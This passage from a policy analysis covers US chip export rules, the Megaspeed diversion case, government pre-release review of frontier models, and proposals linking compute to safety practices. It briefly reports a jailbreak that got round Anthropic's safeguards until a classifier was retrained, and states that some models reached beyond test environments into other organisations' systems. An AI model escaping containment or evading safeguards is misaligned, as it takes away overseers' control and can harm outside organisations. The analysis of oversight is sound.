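In the middle group, a buyer could get chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million each year, equal to about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Larger orders counted towards the country's limit, which its government could roughly double by making security commitments to the United States.

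A company that wanted still more could apply to become a validated end user, a buyer that the US government has approved in advance. One of the two kinds of approval, universal status, was open to companies from the United States and allied countries and let them build data centres in most of the world. They could put no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7% in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore put up to 70,000 of them in India, and an American one had to keep at least 500,000 at home.

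National status was for companies from the middle group and covered one country at a time. The number of H100s a company could install rose in steps to about 320,000 per country, more than six times the ordinary limit for the whole country.

To qualify, a company had to show that it could protect its buildings and networks, vet its staff, screen its customers and avoid depending on Chinese suppliers. Once approved, it had to keep meeting these standards, report regularly on its chips and let American officials inspect its sites. If it did not, the United States could withdraw the approval and stop further deliveries.

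National status was the closest that American chip policy has come to staged debt relief. A company could get some access without approval and much more by meeting conditions that outsiders checked. Unlike debt relief, it had no completion point, so a validated company would have had to keep satisfying the United States for as long as it wanted new chips. This would have reduced the risk of backsliding.

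The rule also required sellers to get permission to export the weights of the most powerful unpublished models. Even in allied countries, the recipient had to store the weights in a facility that met some of the security standards for validated end users.

### Who objected, and what became of the rule

Nvidia, the software company Oracle and the European Commission attacked the rule. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the allied group, so a Polish company faced limits that a German one in the same single market did not. Neither company could change its group by improving its security. Governments in the middle group, several of them friendly to the United States, resented what looked like a second-class ranking.

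The companies also argued that buyers would turn to Chinese chips instead. This was a reasonable long-term worry, but the argument was weaker in 2025, when China could not make enough advanced chips for its own developers. Supporters of the rule could reply that the United States had the most to gain from setting conditions while it had little competition.

Exporters had to comply with most of the rule by 15 May 2025 and with the rest by January 2026. On 13 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, objecting to the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the administration promised a new regime without settling what it would contain, and that companies were then unsure which parts of the old rule still applied.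 BIS did not formally rescind the old rule until November 2026.

BIS never enforced the rule, so nobody knows whether companies would have improved their security to get more chips. A company that spent money in early 2025 preparing to qualify got nothing for it under the rule. The next time the United States offers chips in return for costly security work, buyers may reasonably wait to see whether the offer lasts.

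### Selling to China

In January 2026 the Trump administration relaxed its rules on AI chip exports to China and Macau. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review some licence applications case by case instead of presuming denial. The change covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory speed, such as Nvidia's H200, which performs as many operations per second as the H100 but has more and faster memory. The presumption of denial still applies to Nvidia's newer, more powerful chips.

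To get case-by-case review, the seller must certify several things:

- **Supply:** The sale will not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American customers.
- **Volume:** Total sales of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the computing power that the seller has shipped to customers in the United States in the same model.
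- **Users:** The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and no such user will have remote access to them.
- **Customer checks:** The buyer screens its own customers and guards its site. If it rents out computing power, the seller must list the intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
- **Model weights:** A buyer that rents out the chips will not pass weights trained on them to anyone whom the application did not name, unless BIS agrees.
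- **Testing:** An independent American laboratory will check every shipment in the United States before it leaves.

The laboratory tests a sample from each batch to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the seller declared. It does not test the AI models that buyers train on the chips. It must have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. BIS can disqualify it at any time, and sellers who use it then lose case-by-case review until they find another laboratory. This is stronger verification than the debt relief scheme usually had, but chip performance is fairly easy to check.

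The checks on customers are much weaker than the laboratory tests of chip speed, which cannot establish who will use a chip once it is in China. BIS relies on the seller for information about remote users, and the seller relies on the data centre, which must establish who its customers are. BIS says it will routinely confirm the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but American officials can visit a site in China only with the Chinese government's cooperation.

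The volume limit depends on Nvidia's American sales, not on how Chinese buyers behave. If Nvidia has shipped 400,000 H200s to American customers, it can sell up to 200,000 to China, however good or bad the buyers' security is. The limit may well slow China's progress, but it gives buyers no reason to behave better.

The government also wanted money in return for licences. In August 2025 Nvidia and its main American competitor, AMD, agreed to hand over 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. In December President Trump announced that the government's share would be 25% for the H200. The January rule covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States first, where a laboratory can test them and the government can charge a tariff.

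BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year under the new policy. It reserved the right to refuse any of them, even if the seller met every condition. By contrast, a country in the HIPC Initiative knew which reforms would bring it debt relief.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese developer that could not buy a chip could often rent one in another country. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had concluded in 2009 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore let a customer in China use chips that no seller could have supplied to it.

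The administration narrowed this gap on 19 November 2026 with BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Sellers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide significant computing power to companies from China or another embargoed country. The threshold is a total TPP of 12 million, equal to about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between two buildings. Systems that recommend products or posts to users are exempt.

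The rule also applies after the sale. If a data centre operator buys chips for Malaysian customers and later rents a significant number of them to a Chinese company, it needs a licence for the change, even if it was not a party to the original export. Operators that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or face restrictions on future supplies. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements contestable. Even so, the rule turns a single check at the time of sale into a continuing condition, which the United States can enforce by restricting future supplies.

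Sellers also need a licence for shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because BIS considers the risk of diversion (sending goods on to a forbidden user or country) unusually high there. Companies with American owners are exempt if the seller reports the shipments. A seller therefore needs a licence to supply a Malaysian-owned data centre but not an American-owned one in Malaysia, even if the Malaysian company is more careful. Polish companies were at a similar disadvantage under the Diffusion Rule. BIS also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system. These penalties would affect the whole country, including companies that had followed the rules.

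During 2026 the administration also considered asking large foreign buyers to invest in the United States or provide security guarantees. BIS lists neither requirement among the changes in the November rule. A security guarantee could reduce diversion if the host government could enforce it. An investment requirement would not make the chips safer, and it would favour the richest buyers.

Congress could set its own conditions through the annual defence bill. Because that bill passes nearly every year, legislators attach many other proposals to it. In 2025 the Senate's version would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China, but negotiators dropped this from the final bill. The supply condition in the January 2026 rule has a similar aim. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed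 Services Committee had passed their versions of the 2027 bill by mid-October 2026. Any chip provisions in them will take effect only if both chambers agree on the same text and it becomes law.

### Megaspeed: a test of verification

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, was for a long time one of Nvidia's larger customers. US investigators have spent more than a year examining whether it sent advanced chips to China.

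According to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026), Senator Mike Rounds told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that Commerce investigators had asked for records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the committee that his staff had visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and found no evidence of diversion. However, some equipment was still in boxes, and Megaspeed appeared unwilling to let the visitors inspect some of the boxes. Nvidia's lawyer then halted shipments.

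An inspector who counts chips has to see all of them. Suppose a data centre has bought 10,000 chips, of which 8,000 are running and the owner says the other 2,000 are in boxes. If the owner will not open the boxes, the inspector cannot confirm where a fifth of the order is. Even a complete count shows only where the chips were that day, not who uses them over the internet. Nvidia was right to treat the refusal as a reason to stop selling, because otherwise any buyer could hide missing chips by refusing to open the boxes.

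One company's refusal to sell was not enough to keep Nvidia chips from Megaspeed, a buyer under investigation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reports that Bloomberg found Megaspeed imported $787 million worth of the chips after Nvidia says it cut the company off. The chips may have come from other sellers or from earlier orders.

On 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia's decision, the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six companies it linked to Megaspeed on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. American companies now need a licence to sell them goods, software or technology, and officials usually refuse. Companies on the list also struggle to get spare parts and updates for equipment they already own (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). This partly addresses the difficulty of taking chips back, because a data centre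 without repairs will gradually lose capacity. The listing may also have a loophole for weaker chips (Shilov, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*).

Much of the case remains unproven:

| Claim | What supports it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed refused a full inspection | Huang's testimony about what his staff reported | Nvidia's account is that Megaspeed "appeared unwilling" |
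| Megaspeed kept importing Nvidia chips after June 2025 | Bloomberg's findings | Reported by the press |
| Megaspeed's chips reached data centres in Shanghai | Press reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren cited at the hearing | Alleged; Huang testified that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips |
| Megaspeed poses a significant risk of diversion | The Commerce Department's decision | An official finding of risk, not of guilt |
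| Megaspeed committed a crime | A Justice Department investigation | Undecided |

Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and says it obeys all applicable laws, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). The Commerce Department based the listing on the risk of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion, so it did not have to prove that any chip had reached China. But diversion does happen. In a separate case, the Justice Department announced in December 2025 that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling offences after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips.

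Nvidia also had a conflict of interest in the Malaysian inspections, because it was checking a customer whose orders it wanted. EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Says Megaspeed Ties Were Routine After China Intelligence Report* (2026) cites a New York Times report that put one Megaspeed affiliate's equipment purchases at $4.8 billion or more. Huang also had a past personal relationship with Megaspeed's former head. He resigned in November 2026 after admitting it, and the board reinstated him less than two weeks later. None of this shows that Nvidia's staff were lenient with Megaspeed, but the question would hardly arise with an independent inspector. Huang told senators that he did not know when Nvidia had informed the Commerce Department that it had stopped selling to Megaspeed. Any scheme that relies on sellers to find problems should require them to report what they find at once.

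The government was slow too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four departments had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months, but that Commerce had "the pen". Senator Pete Ricketts has asked why it took so long. Commerce may have had good reasons to wait, since a listing can ruin a company and the criminal investigation was still open. But a department that promotes American exports faces some of the same pressure as a lender that wants to keep lending. Commerce's BIS issued the November rule, but according to BIS (2026) the Treasury and the National Security Council directed it and the Treasury helped write it, which may be a sign of this pressure.

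The committee expects to question Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 17 December and has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for records of the investigation. Huang said that Nvidia had created two senior compliance posts, formed a board committee on national security and export controls, and deployed technology to help detect smuggling.

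### What the conditions are for

Most of the conditions serve national security or American industry.

| Purpose | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Security | No military users; customer checks; lists of remote users; secure data centres; limits on moving weights; extra licences where diversion is likely |
| Trade | No delay to American orders; no loss of factory capacity; half of an American company's computing power kept at home (Diffusion Rule) |
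| Revenue | A share of sales to China; investment in the United States (considered in 2026) |
| Safety of the models that buyers train | No direct condition; secure storage of weights helps indirectly |

A few conditions have more than one purpose. The 50% limit on sales to China protects American buyers' supply, and BIS also intends it to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States.

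The rules on weights come closest to a safety reform. A thief who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so a developer that stores them securely protects the public as well as its own business. But the January 2026 rule mainly governs who receives the weights, and a securely stored model can still be dangerous. None of the conditions in the table requires a developer to test its models for dangerous abilities, let outsiders examine them or report serious incidents. Several proposals would add such conditions or build enforcement into the chips.

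Export controls sort buyers mainly by nationality. Under the November rule, a Chinese developer needs permission to rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia and a French developer does not, whatever their safety records. The controls also do not cover domestic sales, so Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which make the strongest public models, can buy chips for data centres in the United States without an export licence. The US government therefore cannot use export licences to set conditions on how these companies use those chips.

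## US government review of AI models before release

Export licences for chips give the US government little say over what developers do inside the United States. In 2026 it began to intervene at a later stage, by having officials or outside evaluators review models before the public can use them. The Trump administration calls this review voluntary. But in June it forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models, and two weeks later OpenAI limited a release at the government's request.

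### The order of 2 June

The Trump administration took office promising to leave AI companies alone. It began to change course in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally capable at hacking, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Officials drafted an executive order under which developers could let the government examine such models early. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some company executives were already flying to Washington (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*).

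Trump told reporters that the draft could get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had called him shortly before to relay the industry's worry that a voluntary review would become mandatory. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* also cites a report that some chief executives could not attend.

The leaked draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model. The version Trump signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), cut this to 30 days and kept the rest of the review almost word for word. It has four steps:

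1. The National Security Agency (NSA) sets a classified threshold for hacking ability. A model above it is a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", organisations that get it early.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

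The 30 days end when the developer's partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on how long the public must wait after that. For example, a developer that planned to supply its partners on 1 October could let officials start testing on 1 September. The threshold covers only hacking, so a model would not qualify just because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

The order changed less than the argument over it might suggest. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* notes that most major developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release. The order also contains no penalty for developers that don't take part. But in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues expected those developers to be at a disadvantage in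 winning government contracts and getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources.

Under a clause in both the draft and the final order, nothing in the section on model review authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause limits only that section, so officials keep whatever powers they have under other laws. The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

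### Anthropic has to fix a safeguard

Anthropic released a model called Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It offered Mythos, a version without the same safeguards, only to trusted organisations. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from both models, and Anthropic took them offline.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. An official said Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness, according to Digital Today, and Sacks said the same of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic disputed how serious the weakness was. According to Techopedia, the company argued that researchers could get the same behaviour from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that the work in question was routine defensive research.

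Anthropic then retrained a classifier, a program that monitors a model for signs of misuse. CAISI found that the retrained classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of attempts. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

This episode is much closer to debt relief than anything in the June order. The government withheld access to a market, Anthropic made a specific change, a separate office checked the change, and the government restored access. But Anthropic had no list of triggers, and learned what the government wanted only around the time it lost access.

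The 99% figure also doesn't cover repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). But a developer can notice and ban a user who keeps trying, so the protection depends on monitoring as well as the classifier.

### OpenAI has to wait

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also reportedly called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn him not to release GPT-5.6 without approval.

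OpenAI complied and on 26 June gave the model to about 20 companies (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). It sent the government the names of potential customers, and the government gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved a wide release. OpenAI released the model to the public the next day, 13 days after the preview began.

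There is no public evidence that OpenAI had to change the model. Nextgov's *OpenAI's advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026) found it unclear whether the company made any changes, and OpenAI did not answer Nextgov's questions.

OpenAI's announcements suggest that the main safeguards were ready before the wait began. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on the first day of the preview, describes classifiers that check answers as the model writes them, reviews of suspicious accounts, and 700,000 hours of chip time spent on automated attempts to break the safeguards. OpenAI cited the same figure at the general release, according to IT Brief UK. By then it had also announced stricter login requirements for some users of its most cyber-focused models, and further limits on access for high-risk organisations and places. Those measures could have come from the government's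 review, or from the continued testing and early customer feedback that OpenAI had planned for the preview.

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| How the government acted | Export controls, three days after release | A request before release |
| Who had access meanwhile | Nobody in the general public | About 20 companies |
| Known change to safeguards | Retrained classifier | None publicly linked to the review |
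| Who tested | CAISI | CAISI |
| Length of the restriction | 19 days | 13 days |

Delaying a model's release can make the public safer even if the model doesn't change, because early users can fix their own software before attackers get the same tool. But a delay gives the developer no reason to improve its safeguards unless better safeguards would shorten it. Under debt relief's floating completion point, countries could shorten their wait by meeting the conditions sooner, but OpenAI had no published list of conditions to meet.

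### Is this a licence?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration has created a de facto licensing system. The administration first showed with Anthropic that it could take a model off the market. Two weeks later it asked OpenAI to hold back a model, and OpenAI agreed. In August the administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework that the June order called for, but did not publish it. The think tank concludes that the treatment of Anthropic is an implicit threat to every developer with a new model.

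Jonathan Iwry, of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, had similarly called the government's approach a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, had described it as an informal licensing regime with no consistent rules.

The White House rejected this account. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios, adding that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the clause in the June order and said any testing or meetings were voluntary. Earlier in June, the White House had said it had no plan to extend the Anthropic controls to other companies. OpenAI presented the limited preview as a choice, but did not want it to become the "long-term default".

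The official was right about the law, since nobody has identified a statute that required OpenAI to obtain permission. It is less clear what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. On 26 June, Anthropic's models had been offline for two weeks, and OpenAI could not know when they would return. Even a modest chance of the same treatment would have made a short delay seem better than refusing. A request can therefore work much like a condition when the government has recently punished another company.

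The lack of a formal licence still mattered, mostly to OpenAI's disadvantage. Under a licensing law, a developer would normally know what it had to show and could challenge a refusal in court. On 9 September, the advocacy group ARI and others asked Trump to publish the framework (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). While it stays secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the government is asking for too much or too little, or whether it asks the same of every company.

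### The White House Accord

Over the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments, in some cases into other organisations' systems. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. In later statements the White House named SpaceX instead of xAI.

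*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out four layers of checks. A company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check it independently. An independent committee of the company's board should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

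The accord had no dates until early December, when the companies agreed on several with the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force chaired by the Director of National Intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form the internal safety team, hire the outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
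- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

The auditors have no set date for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who had not yet looked at any models. The IMF's evaluators would have rated most of these steps as shallow.

The accord also offers no benefit for compliance and sets no penalty for failure. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. It is therefore a set of promises rather than a case of conditionality, unless companies expect the government to punish them informally. They have some reason to expect this, since Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work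 with a 120-day clock* that when the task force began work in October, it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

The accord could still be useful. Six competitors have accepted the same structure, and the deadlines are public, so it is easy to see who misses one. The accord also mentions that laws or regulations might eventually follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. If Congress does nothing, the accord's success will depend on whether boards will delay a profitable model when an auditor they pay finds a problem.

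### Four proposals for a law

By early December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals for regulating frontier models. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). In October *Politico* had published a fourth proposal, a draft that Anthropic was circulating to lawmakers. None of the four is law. Hashim (2026) criticises Anthropic's draft at length in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*.

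| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block a model | Safety standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan, revised version) | Independent verification organisations | The federal government | No binding federal standard |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | The federal government, whose approval a developer needs before release | Whatever federal approval requires |
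| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside companies | The Commerce Secretary | Set by the government |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | Commerce could not set one |

MONITOR and Anthropic's draft differ most in practice when the regulator does nothing. MONITOR keeps a model off the market until the government approves it, so a slow or understaffed regulator delays the developer. Anthropic's draft lets the model go on sale unless the Commerce Department persuades a judge to stop it, so a slow regulator exposes the public to risk. In debt relief terms, MONITOR's approval requirement works like a prior action, whereas Anthropic's draft leaves the government in the position of a lender that has already paid.

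Under Anthropic's draft, the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require the court to weigh the harm from leaving the model on the market.

Anthropic understandably wanted a judge involved, because it had lost its market overnight in June without a hearing. The Center for American Progress, which doesn't sell models, also wants courts to review any restriction, but it would let the government restrict a model temporarily first. That seems better, because a dangerous model can do damage before a court rules, and a developer that wins a few weeks later has lost only those weeks.

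Anthropic's draft is weakest on who does the testing. Evaluators would not need a licence or have to meet any official standard, so developers could pick the most lenient ones. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicts that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits". The US chip rules address this problem by letting the Commerce Department disqualify a testing laboratory. Hashim does credit the draft with good provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the part that overrides state laws. None of the three congressional proposals would override stronger state laws.

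The SAFE AI Act would regulate companies' internal work the most. Evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. CAISI could also require a developer to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep humans overseeing its research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. This liability would apply even if evaluators missed the danger, but a company might not be able to pay for a very large disaster.

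Timing is a serious weakness of the SAFE AI Act. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-5.6 in July. At that pace it would release about six more models before the main rules applied. Some delay is hard to avoid, since the government would have to write standards and hire people able to apply them.

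### The European Union's powers

The European Union already has a law of the kind that Congress is debating. Its AI Act places binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw the model or recall it. A provider that fails to comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

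A developer does not need the Commission's approval before it releases a general-purpose model, but the EU can take away market access later. This approach avoids delaying harmless models. It works best for models that a company runs on its own computers, because the company can switch off access for European users, which it cannot do once it has published the weights.

The EU's duties are public and apply to every provider above the same thresholds, so a company can prepare for them in a way that Anthropic could not in June. The Commission's leverage is also limited, because a developer that finds the terms too demanding can stay out of Europe, and the Commission can't stop it from using or selling the same model elsewhere.

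### Capacity, delay and favouritism

Government testers may not be able to keep up with new models. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who noted that developers had recently released six models in three months. If each review took 90 days, testers would be reviewing about six models at any time. A 30-day limit would reduce that to two, but testers would still have to review the same number of models a year, with a third of the time for each. The Brennan Center adds that testers and developers may disagree about how serious a weakness is, and that repairs take time even when they agree. Under a voluntary system, the developer can release the model when the 30 days are up.

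FRONTIER and MONITOR would ease the shortage by having independent organisations do the testing. Developers can also lend expertise, as OpenAI did when it sent staff to Washington, but officials then come to rely on the company they are examining, much as the IMF relies on figures from the governments it lends to. Testers could save more time by concentrating on models that are clearly more capable than those already on sale.

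Delay can harm safety as well as profits. In *GPT-5.6*, its report on the model's safety, OpenAI argues that the model is better at finding and fixing weaknesses than at exploiting them in real attacks, and that defenders should use this advantage before it narrows. Twenty companies with early access are a small share of those who need to defend themselves. The June order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that may need such tools.

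The standard reply is to give trusted partners early access, which is a good answer if the list of partners grows quickly. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that review slows developers down but think the seriousness of the hacking threat justifies the delay. They also suggest that large companies may hesitate to adopt new models that nobody has checked. The worry about losing ground to China looks weak for a delay of 13 days, because a developer can keep training its next model while officials test the last one. It would be stronger if reviews routinely took months, which is a reason to keep a firm time limit.

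The risk of political favouritism is harder to address. A government that helps choose early customers can reward its friends. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration that secretly lets the Republican National Committee, but not the Democrats, use a new model before an election. It also points to the US administration's long dispute with Anthropic over military uses of AI, which began months before the export controls. If Anthropic is right that rival models had the same weakness, the unequal treatment looks worse.

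The administration's defenders can reply that Anthropic refused to fix a specific problem and regained access to its market once CAISI confirmed the fix. OpenAI also had to wait, although it had no comparable dispute with the government. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that another administration might legitimately have done the same. Both explanations fit what happened, and the government's secrecy makes it hard to choose between them. Published criteria would help, though some details of how to hack a model would have to stay confidential.

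Frazier and Rozenshtein also argue that rejecting a formal process does not keep politics out, because officials will still intervene when a model frightens them, but case by case and under pressure. They wrote this a week before Trump signed the order, and the treatment of Anthropic less than three weeks later confirmed their prediction.

Any of these reviews would burden small developers more than large ones. Levi and colleagues advise companies to prepare staff and procedures for classified testing, including security clearances. OpenAI could spare experts to spend weeks in Washington, but a company with 30 employees might have to send the people who were building its next model. Such a company may also have only one product, so a month's delay could cost it a month's revenue.

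Few small companies probably build models powerful enough to need review, but the June order's threshold is classified. A critic quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* points out that most researchers have no security clearance, so they won't know whether the model they are training is covered. A developer can ask the government, but this helps only if the answer comes quickly. Exempting companies by size would be a mistake, because a small company's model can be just as dangerous as a large one's. The government could instead pay for the tests and lend small developers staff who already have clearances, much as the IMF and the World Bank helped Somalia meet the conditions for debt relief.

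## Proposals to supply compute in return for verified safety practices

Several researchers have proposed linking chip supply to model testing, so that a developer's access to computing power depends on how it behaves. The conditions on American chip export licences do not require developers to test their models, and developers whose models do well when tested in pre-release reviews get no extra computing power.

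Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, suggested that the United States supply its most advanced chips only to organisations that accepted minimum standards, according to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023). Later proposals are more detailed.

| Proposal | What the recipient gains | What it must do | If it falls short |
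|---|---|---|---|
| Chip exports conditioned on safety | Wider sales for chipmakers, more chips for buyers | Build in or accept monitoring | Chips lose some capability |
| Customer checks | Rented computing power | Identify itself | The cloud company cuts it off |
| Risk-weighted permits | Cheaper permission to train models | Satisfy independent evaluators | It needs more permits, and pays penalties if it cheats |
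| Conditional treaty | Trade and shared benefits for member countries | Accept audits of large models | The country pauses the model's development |
| Nuclear-style bargain | Access to AI technology | Accept inspections | Member countries cut off supplies |

### Chip exports conditioned on safety

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that refusing access outright can make AI harder to oversee, because people turn to smuggled chips or unmonitored providers. Refusal also hurts poorer countries the most. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%, so most other countries depend on foreign suppliers or on models they can download.

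Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, would instead reduce export restrictions on manufacturers that build certified safety features into their chips. He proposes three rules to start with:

1. The chips keep a signed record of every training run above a set size.
2. The most capable models run only on registered installations, so that nobody can secretly copy them.
3. The chips report regularly that they are complying. A chip that misses a report loses some capability but does not shut down at once.

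None of these rules requires a developer to make a model safer. Gomes says they are meant to create a reliable record and would leave developers free to train and deploy what they like. The reward would also go mainly to Nvidia, through increased sales, rather than to the developers that buy its chips, who would have to do any safety work. Gomes does want an international body to eventually check that developers have completed safety tests before deployment, which would be much closer to debt relief.

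### Customer checks by cloud companies

Banks must verify their customers' identities. Egan and Heim would extend this duty to cloud companies whose customers rent more than a set amount of compute. The companies would keep records, report customers that matched high-risk profiles to the Commerce Department, and refuse service to any customer the government considered dangerous.

Cloud companies already record how long each customer uses their chips, because they bill for it, and they can cut off access immediately. A customer could try to avoid the checks by splitting its work among several companies, so those companies would have to share information. Some developers own their data centres, so no cloud company can check them. Egan and Heim suggest that large companies using their own chips might keep similar records.

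A careless developer can pass an identity check, so these checks alone do not make access to compute depend on safety. But a government could add safety conditions to them. Trager and colleagues, for example, proposed that developers should need a licence to train very large models, and that cloud companies could turn away any developer without one.

### Risk-weighted permits

Christoph proposes making developers pay for risk through tradeable compute permits. A regulator would cap the total compute available for high-stakes training runs, and developers would need permits for their share. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier, so developers with better safeguards would need fewer permits.

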